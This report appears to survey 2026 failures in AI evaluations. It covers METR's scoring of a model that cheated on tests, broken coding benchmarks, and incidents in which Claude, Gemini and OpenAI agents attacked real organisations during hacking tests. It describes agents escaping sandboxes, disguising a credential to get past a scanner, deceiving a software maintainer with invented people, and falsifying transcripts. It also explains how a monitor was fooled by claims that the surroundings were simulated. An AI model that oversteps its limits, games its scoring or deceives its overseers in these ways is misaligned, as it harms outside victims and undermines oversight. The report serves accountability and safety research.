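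*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, criticises Anthropic's procedures (CoT, or chain of thought, is a model's written reasoning). But it also notes that Anthropic did not rely much on readable reasoning when it argued that its models were safe. Anthropic says it has little confidence that any leading model's reasoning fully shows how the model reached its answer. This limits the damage to Anthropic's own safety argument. Such errors would matter more to outside evaluators who rely on the reasoning, as METR did when it read GPT-5's to judge whether the model was underperforming on purpose.

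OpenAI has disclosed a similar error. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the reasoning of some recent OpenAI models was visible to the models that scored them during training. OpenAI found the problem when it scanned its past training runs with software it had built to detect it. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected scorer handled 1.5% of attempts.

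OpenAI found no clear effect on the scores, and its measure of how well the models' reasoning supports monitoring stayed fairly constant. Redwood mostly agreed that the damage was probably small, but pointed out that the evidence would look much the same if a model had occasionally written about wanting power, received lower scores for it and learned to stop. It put the chance that the models had learned to suppress concerning statements of this kind at roughly 3%. It worried more that companies would still be making such mistakes when their models became more dangerous.

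### One set of runs, three results

METR's difficulty in testing GPT-5.6 Sol was deciding how to score a model that cheated. METR summarises a model's ability to do long tasks with a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs, not by how long the model can work on its own (METR, 2026).

METR gives each model about 230 tasks, most of them in software, and typically makes eight runs of each. It then fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

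chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. For a model with an h of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, the formula gives an 82% chance of success on a one-hour task and 40% on a 24-hour task.

In June 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had tested with its usual scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests METR would use to score it. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

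The estimate depended heavily on what METR did with these runs:

| How METR counted detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model did the same things in each case. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

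Each method is defensible, but none shows what Sol could have done without cheating. Counting every cheat as a failure can understate a model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task may also be able to solve it properly. Counting cheats as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving them out avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

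METR had few long tasks. According to METR (2026), the suite contains 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had measured how long people take for only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours, so the figures of 71 and 270 hours both come from extending the curve beyond any task that Sol attempted.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. Even the lowest depends on how well METR detected cheating, because any cheat it missed counts as a success. METR also believes that the wording of tasks and the scaffold's instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

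METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models in software and research, and that it could not fully automate AI research. METR based this on the long-term trend in AI ability and on other test scores that OpenAI shared. The conclusion may well be right, but the measurement METR set out to make contributed little to it. To get a better measurement, METR would have needed to close the loopholes and rerun those tasks.

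METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, reasoning that if OpenAI can detect and report cheating, it should also be able to detect more dangerous tendencies, such as systematically seeking power. METR credited OpenAI with monitoring internal use and with not training against the model's reasoning, which reduces the pressure on a model to conceal its intentions. It also warned that it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection. Accidentally exposing the model's reasoning to reward code would make a drop in misbehaviour even harder to interpret.

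### A mistake in METR's own calculation

Three months before the Sol evaluation, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. The software should have chosen the values of h and β that best matched a model's results, but it also penalised large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. Statisticians often use such penalties, called regularisation, to prevent extreme results.

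The penalty made strong models' time horizons too long. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks, so its curve falls to 50% only near the longest tasks in the suite, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at an even longer task length. When METR fixed the mistake on 3 March 2026, recent models' 50% time horizons fell by up to 20%. The penalty tended to make weak models' time horizons too short, so it also made progress from old models to new ones look somewhat faster than it was.

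METR does not say when the mistake began. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first calculated time horizons in March 2025 and kept the same method when it enlarged the suite, so the mistake may have lasted about a year. METR publishes its analysis code and data, so outsiders can look for such mistakes too.

The correction was small compared with the other uncertainties. METR's confidence intervals often run from half the estimate to double it, mainly because the results depend heavily on which tasks are in the suite. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of just under 12 hours after the correction. Counting only METR's private tasks, it was 7 hours 11 minutes, largely because the model had done very well on five public AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

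METR also found that doing better on easy tasks could lower a model's time horizon. When it changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. Unexpected failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve. Without those failures, the curve can fall more steeply and reach a 50% success rate at a shorter task length. A reviewer who saw only the two time horizons would wrongly conclude that the model with the perfect record on short tasks was less capable.

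### Coding tests that rejected correct programs

METR's penalty inflated strong models' results, but flawed tests in SWE-bench, a popular programming benchmark, lowered scores. Its problems come from real open-source software projects. A model receives a bug description and the project's code, and must write a fix without seeing the tests that will score it. The fix counts only if it passes every test.

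OpenAI knew that some of the original tests rejected correct fixes. In 2024 it had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and selected 500 for an improved version called SWE-bench Verified. Many developers then used it to report their models' progress.

By early 2026 that progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark, so it audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any flaw they reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the audited problems.

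That percentage applies to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because its model struggled with them. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set of 500. In about 49 of these, the tests accepted only fixes written in a particular way. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the problem description, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In about 26 others, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. The remaining seven or so had other faults.

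A routine check of the harness with the official solution would not have exposed the overly strict tests, because programmers wrote them to check that particular change to the software. A reviewer needs to try a correct solution written differently. Stronger models made this easier by producing many such solutions, and OpenAI used the models' repeated failures to decide where to look. The flaws still remained for 18 months, from the benchmark's publication in August 2024 to the audit's in February 2026.

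A model that solved every problem except these 82 would score 83.6%. The best score was already 80.9%, so the benchmark seemed to have little room to measure improvement. But models had also passed some of the flawed problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone.

OpenAI suspected that GPT-5.2 had seen some of the answers in training. For one problem, the tests required a new setting that the description did not explicitly mention. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the setting from the software's release notes. OpenAI then found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory.

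Strict tests lowered scores on the benchmark and remembered answers raised them, so a plausible score could still be a poor measure of a model's ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The audit was better at finding strict tests than lenient ones because it covered problems that o3 often failed. Tests that accept bad fixes would more often be among the other 362 problems, so 16% is a minimum for the whole benchmark.

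OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Later in 2026, it audited SWE-bench Pro too. An automated review of all 731 public tasks flagged 286 as possibly broken. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these to be broken. In a separate review, software engineers, five per task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

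By then, the best models had scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, passing about 587 tasks. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 tasks were sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Tests that accepted incomplete work were the main fault in about 30 tasks according to the researchers and their agents, and in about 69 according to the engineers. Neither figure is large enough to explain all the broken tasks the best model passed. It may also have guessed requirements that the description left out, or found the answer elsewhere.

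The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes instead of solving the tasks.

These errors matter for safety because OpenAI uses coding ability to help judge whether a model is approaching one of its danger thresholds. A few points on a public benchmark would probably not decide that alone, since the company also runs its own tests. To correct the scores, OpenAI would need to repair or remove the broken tasks and score the models again. Adding 16 or 30 points to a model's score would not correct it, because some of the errors had raised the score.

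## Security tests accidentally connected to the internet

A mistake in the network settings of a hacking test can harm people unconnected to the test, whereas most other harness errors only produce a wrong score. In 2026, models from Anthropic and Google broke into real organisations' computers during exercises that should have been sealed off from the internet, and Meta disclosed a similar incident.

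### How a hacking test should work

Developers often measure a model's hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises. Testers hide a piece of secret information, the flag, on a made-up company's machine, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. The testers don't prescribe a method because they want to see what the model can work out for itself.

The exercise normally takes place on a network with no outside connection. Testers make the fake company realistic, because success against an obviously artificial target would be weak evidence of the danger to a real one. They also switch off the classifiers, programs that block attempts to use a public model for hacking, because the test could hardly run with them on. When Anthropic later ran its classifiers on three transcripts of such exercises, the classifiers triggered before the end of the instructions.

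These choices are safe only if the test network is cut off from the internet. The model has been told to attack, has few safeguards beyond its own training, and has good reason to expect that a realistic target is fake. If someone leaves a connection open, the test can become a real attack. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

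### Four incidents involving Claude

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The tests came from Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models' hacking skills. Anthropic had told the models in every prompt that they had no internet access, but they were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag, the hidden text they had to find.

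Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, added an incident from January to the three counted in July. Those three covered six runs, because Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked the same company in four of them, and the January run brought the total to seven. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* confirms that Irregular built all four exercises.

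| Model | Date | Runs | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | 1 | Gained full control of an outsider's machine, changed its settings and read one person's private information |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April to July 2026 | 4 | Copied a company's user records and probably deleted at least one account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | April to July 2026 | 1 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
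| Internal research model | April to July 2026 | 1 | Broke into one company's system, copied files and left software for controlling it remotely |

Anthropic says the earliest of the incidents it disclosed in July happened in April, but it gives no exact dates. A spokesperson declined to name the victims, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In July, Anthropic considered the Opus 4.7 attack the most damaging because the model had reached several hundred rows of a working company's data. The Mythos 5 attack could have spread much further, but the site hosting the software removed it within about an hour. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new software in isolation to examine it.

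Two of the exercises had also become impossible to complete. The test environment automatically shut down the internal research model's target after 24 hours, while the model was still working, and the model then looked elsewhere. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness stopped the command from working. It tried seven more times during the run. When researchers replayed the internal model's run with a clear way to stop, it abandoned the task every time within four turns of losing its target. A clear way to stop would probably have prevented that model's attack even with the internet connection open.

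### Why nobody noticed for months

Anthropic found the January incident in August, about seven months after it happened. The April activity went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic had the transcripts all along, but it generally ran automated checks on only a sample of them, after the tests had finished. It had put more effort into monitoring its staff's use of the models, and says this monitoring missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". By 30 July the company had reached two of the three victims it then knew about, and neither had detected the intrusion.

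Fairly simple alerts might have caught these runs, each of which involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. Software could have warned testers that a supposedly isolated machine was contacting public addresses, or that a model had tried to stop eight times and was still running.

The delay also meant that Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February without knowing that an early version had attacked an outsider's computer during the January run. The company already had a record of the attack. The finished model might have behaved better, but reviewers unaware of the attack couldn't investigate that.

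Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. It identified the first three incidents the next day, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

The July review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. The AI agent that the company used for the search missed a set of runs that also had a connection. Anthropic found these runs, which included the January incident, in August while gathering transcripts for METR.

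Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, this time including those from reinforcement learning and many tests unrelated to hacking. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that had these signs. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

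The wider search makes it less likely that Anthropic overlooked another group of connected runs. Claude found all four known cases, but this is only modest evidence that it reliably recognised attacks in the transcripts it read, because a search that catches 70% of such cases would still find all four about a quarter of the time.

Anthropic tested one of its existing offline monitors, also built on Claude, and found that it would probably have missed the Mythos 5 attack. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this. When researchers removed the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. The September search may have used different instructions, but any search in which one model reads another's justifications could make the same mistake.

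A separate check of recent internal evaluations found that models had made use of several misconfigured test environments, although Anthropic found no case in which this had compromised outside systems.

### How much was the model's own conduct?

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to a failure of the harness and operations than a failure of alignment. It had told the models that they had no internet access, and thought they had "arguably reasonably" taken the real systems for simulations. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped its attack after recognising a real company.

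By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written. It now blames the open connection and two kinds of misconduct by Claude. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to continue a task even when this could cause harm.

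The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed the information the model had received during its attack, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but while pursuing the flag during the attack, it had clearly drawn that conclusion from only about 1% of the pieces.

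Researchers also replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, adding further signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged that they might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45%, about as often as before. It gave up the original plan only when the researchers inserted a line saying outright that it had reached the public internet. Even then, in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated site where it could carry out the same plan.

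Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it, partly because the fictional target had nearly the same name. More evidence that the company was real made little difference. A notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model interacted with the company's system from 69% to 23%, and an explicit instruction from the operator cut it to zero. A sentence in the original prompt about which systems were off limits might have prevented the most damaging incident.

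The replays also made the good news from July less encouraging. When researchers restarted the internal research model at the point where it had stopped, it stopped again within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so its restraint may have been mostly luck. The replay percentages are uncertain because a replay begins with a history of earlier misbehaviour and another model often has to simulate the computers' responses, but they are better evidence than the single run Anthropic used in July.

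Anthropic says that isolating the network would have prevented the incidents, and that Claude should behave properly when other protections fail. The open connection explains how the models reached outsiders, but not why Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 ignored so many reasons to stop. A review has to consider both the connection and the models' behaviour, because customers will make configuration mistakes too. Anthropic thinks such attacks are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to hack anything and the safeguards are on. However, in simulated coding work unrelated to hacking, Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary of its test environment in about 60% of runs.

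Anthropic's pre-release alignment tests had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. None of them combined a hacking exercise, conflicting signs about whether the environment was real, and a flag that the model could not reach within the rules. Anthropic has since built a test that does. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while the rates for seven other Claude models ranged from 12% to 39%. On the earlier tests, Mythos 5 had generally scored about the same as Mythos Preview. The new test is designed to provoke misbehaviour, so its results don't predict how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use, but a gap this large between models should have been easy to find with the right scenario.

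Anthropic had a weak warning sign. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised on tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure when something legitimately blocked its way. The version without this practice did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Staff found that version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company is now reasonably confident that leaving out the practice was a mistake. OpenAI had made a similar choice with GPT-4o, picking a version that users clearly preferred despite weak evidence against it.

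### What Google, Meta and Irregular said

Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May 2026, during tests that were also run by Irregular. Google confirmed this on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported it. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reports that one fictional target shared its name with a real company, as in the Opus 4.7 incident.

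Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that Gemini had believed the sites were part of the exercise and that Google had made sure the three organisations knew what had happened, according to TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*. Google said the model had stopped by itself each time and caused no harm, and the company did not regard its behaviour as misaligned. Gemini reportedly took no information from the systems (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

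ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google also said it had no need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended. That description is generous, since Gemini stopped only after it had entered three companies' systems. Anthropic had also been reassured when its internal model stopped, until replays showed that it rarely stopped. Google could make its claim much more convincing by publishing the same kind of replay for Gemini.

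Meta said its case involved neither an escape from a secure test environment nor an advanced cyberattack. That is consistent with what happened at Anthropic, where the models didn't need to escape because the internet connection was already open. Meta's statement leaves open whether its model ignored signs that it should stop.

Irregular said the Google incident came from the same problem that had affected other developers' tests. It had told every affected developer in late July, and by September it had fixed all the known issues on its side. The companies affected by this supplier's mistake handled disclosure very differently. Anthropic published its first account within a week of finding the incidents, while Google confirmed its own about seven weeks after Irregular's warning, and only after a newspaper had learned of it.

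METR searched its own tests too. METR (2026) said on 31 August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

### The UK institute's deliberate connection

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access in July 2026 so that they could download tools, as a human attacker could, and show what they were really capable of. The agents worked on virtual machines isolated from the institute's own systems. The test had 122 runs by seven models on two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs.

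Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm.

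The runs weren't independent, so they don't show that Mythos 5 does this in one run out of five. Much of the activity came from a single agent, which left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found these messages and used what it had left behind.

Isolated tests could not have shown this cooperation between separate runs, because it depended on a public website that all the agents could reach. The institute had never seen a model try to manipulate real people in this way. Nobody had instructed the model to deceive anyone. Some prompts wrongly suggested that no solution existed within the rules, which may have encouraged the deception. But similar behaviour occurred in runs where the model had what it needed to solve the task properly.

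The institute is still unsure how far the model understood that it was dealing with real people, according to its technical report, which Willison quotes. Testers can look for the same behaviour in a simulation, and Anthropic later included attempts to deceive code reviewers in its new hacking test. But in that test, the newest Claude models took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were fake. Such a test can't easily distinguish a model that would deceive real people from one that has recognised a simulation.

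Testing with an open internet connection gives more direct evidence, but it puts at risk people who never agreed to take part. The maintainer had to catch the malicious code without knowing it came from a government safety test. The institute accepts that it did not reconsider this risk quickly enough as models improved, and says it will now require a specific justification for internet access.

The institute discovered the problem much sooner than Anthropic did. On 28 July, three days after the activity began, general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Monitoring designed for the test might have stopped the first agent on the first day, before others could use what it had left online. A second testing organisation disclosed further cases on 4 August, the same day as the institute, according to Axios' *Safety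 testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

### METR's independent investigation

Most of what the public knows about the Claude incidents comes from Anthropic, which has already changed its explanation once. Anthropic has released the transcript of the Mythos 5 attack so that others can check its analysis. It has also agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents, with access to other transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. The initial agreement, announced on 9 September, runs for eight weeks and can be extended, according to the Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. The UK institute also plans a review by METR, but was still settling its scope when it published its account.

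METR has since published two other pieces on Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's August risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. METR's 5 November report covers how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research. It is separate from the investigation into the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

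## OpenAI's long-running agents in 2026

Anthropic started checking its hacking tests because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The Claude incidents went unnoticed for months, but OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble about six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI had also recently paused its staff's access to a persistent model that kept getting round restrictions. In September, OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, although a government tester had found that it sometimes attacked targets outside its task. Later that month, OpenAI shelved the next version.

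### A model that kept trying

By May 2026, OpenAI had a model that could work alone for very long periods, and had announced that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. A limited group of staff used it under monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model then behaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access.

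OpenAI doesn't name those tests or give the model's scores, so readers can't tell whether the model had passed a demanding set of agent tests or a few short ones. It says only that tests designed for models that work for shorter periods may miss such behaviour. It also doesn't say when the pause began.

In one incident, OpenAI had the model attempt the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions asked for a submission on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated computer environment it worked in, then found one and posted its method publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission but could not take the information back,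 because other competitors had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries credited the submission. The upload did no obvious harm.

In another incident, the model found that other systems had submitted private solutions to the problem it was working on, and tried to retrieve them from the test's servers. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained a login credential. The model then disguised the credential to get past the scanner, and wrote that this was its purpose in both its comments to the user and its written reasoning.

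Short tests could easily miss this. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, and this one needed an hour to find a way around it. A hundred 20-minute runs would total 33 hours and might still never show the behaviour. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so a short test checks a model while it still remembers them well. In the scanner case, each step could look acceptable by itself, so a monitor that judged one action at a time could miss their overall purpose.

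OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that developers must combine testing with limited, monitored use. The case only partly supports this, because the speedrun upload happened during an internal evaluation, not ordinary staff use. A test could therefore reveal the behaviour if it gave the model a realistic job and enough time, but OpenAI's pre-deployment review apparently included no such test.

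### How OpenAI restored access

OpenAI wrote new tests based on the incidents and trained the model to retain instructions for longer. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session, whereas earlier controls checked single actions. If the monitor detects possible evasion of a restriction, it can pause the session for the user to review. The user can let the work continue if the alarm seems false, so the safeguard depends on someone who probably wants the job finished.

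Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It published no figures for either result.

Some of its examples of low severity are debatable. In one, without a good reason, the model explored its user's other machines and tried to enter those of the user's colleagues. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on its machine. The harm was low because the command timed out before it ran, but a review should find out what a model will attempt.

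The replays also tested the safeguards only against problems OpenAI already knew about. But the company says better results on the new tests coincided with safer behaviour in real use, which is some evidence that the tests measure the right thing. On 20 July, several weeks after restoring limited access, it reported that it had seen no serious circumvention since then.

### The Hugging Face break-in

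On the same day, OpenAI's security staff found evidence linking its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. Neither the July account nor OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) makes clear whether the model OpenAI had paused also led the attack. Either way, monitoring staff sessions could not have caught the attack, because the attackers were agents taking a test.

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can exploit flaws in software. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, running without the safeguards in the customer version.

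OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face that began on 11 July. The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. In its technical investigation, OpenAI found that they also downloaded four private code repositories.

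Each agent had its own sandbox with no direct internet connection, but the sandboxes shared a server that supplied software packages and could reach the internet. Agents used this server to leave messages for one another, and exploited previously unknown flaws in it to get online. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the isolation of thousands of sandboxes depended on the security of this one server.

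OpenAI had already repaired this server once, in early July, after discovering that agents had taken administrator control of it. It rebuilt the server, blocked the flaw they had used and removed a login that all the agents shared. Testing resumed on 7 July. The agents still had the same reason to look for another route to the internet, and just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were back online.

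**The tasks.** That reason was often a task the agents could not complete. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board. Some are impossible because nobody can exploit the specified flaw in the way the task requires. As in Anthropic's exercises with unreachable targets, the agents kept looking for other ways to succeed.

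Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version did not, so the agents could have submitted the answers immediately, and attacking Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

OpenAI says the agents were mainly searching for solutions online. METR thinks they mostly wanted to learn how the scorer worked and were less interested in stealing answers. The difference matters for prevention, because removing the solutions from the internet would have done little to stop agents that already had the answers and wanted to make them look legitimate.

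The agents also influenced one another. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, but continued after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part. Testing one agent at a time cannot show how an agent with doubts will act among hundreds of others that don't share them.

OpenAI later found similar behaviour in its training records. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks, and their unauthorised messages to one another became more serious. The training rewarded some of this behaviour. The model had also trained while agents had an earlier message board and unintended internet access through the package server. A fault in the training equipment in May therefore probably contributed to the model's behaviour in July.

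### The warnings before 20 July

OpenAI already monitored agents' written reasoning in many of its largest training runs and most of its staff's coding sessions, but not in these tests. People received several other warnings, which are the subject of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's own reports give the details:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
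|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders of the July response still did not know about the board |
| 27 June | An alert showed scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents and their message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | The package server had crashed, and responders found unauthorised administrator access | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July |
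| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity involving the package server's accounts | Staff investigated and began stopping the tests |

The June alert resembles the testers' warning about GPT-4o, because someone saw the problem and the work went ahead. Responders had established that the agents were using the server to communicate and to move around the network. But because the test was meant to produce hacking, on-call staff may have taken the scanning as a sign that it was working. The leaders who handled the crash eight days later didn't understand why it mattered that agents were communicating, so they treated it as a security fault to repair. OpenAI now says it should have responded earlier to some of these signals.

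Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. It did not yet know who was responsible and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer checking whether its own data was safe.

The alert on 19 July came from agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. While investigating the alert, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account the agents had used. OpenAI asked Hugging Face about the credentials on 20 July and learned that the company had already replaced two after the break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also come across the name of OpenAI's package server.

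OpenAI identified the source a week after the attack ended, and only because its agents had then attacked OpenAI itself. Hugging Face might soon have identified the source on its own, since it already had the server's name. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July, but six days later it found and stopped another snapshot from that family.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had used the incident to improve the monitors' recall for this kind of behaviour, so the claim is weak evidence of how well they would detect other kinds. And the June alert came two weeks before the breach, so an early warning alone would not have been enough.

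### What METR could check

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, far more than outside testers usually see. Reading them all would have taken too long, so the team left much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable".

OpenAI limited METR's investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts METR reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's own investigation. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. METR's work is good independent evidence about what the agents did, but the explanation of why people let them continue comes from OpenAI alone.

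OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says the report lost nothing important to its conclusions as a result, except where noted. It admits that some of its editorial decisions reflected a wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but it stands by its findings.

Agents tried to falsify their own transcripts because they expected the scorer to read them, and the two reports are hard to reconcile on whether any attempts succeeded. METR found small successful falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its scorers and monitors ultimately see. Both statements could be true if OpenAI keeps a separate record that agents cannot alter, in which case outside investigators should work from that record.

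Soon after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, METR urged companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. The Decoder reports that METR would prefer independent researchers to lead these investigations, or at least review them.

### What OpenAI changed after the break-in

OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and testing that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They must therefore stop even if they are unsure, whereas in June the test continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop.

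OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to deploy. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. The company is training agents to ask for help or stop when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them.

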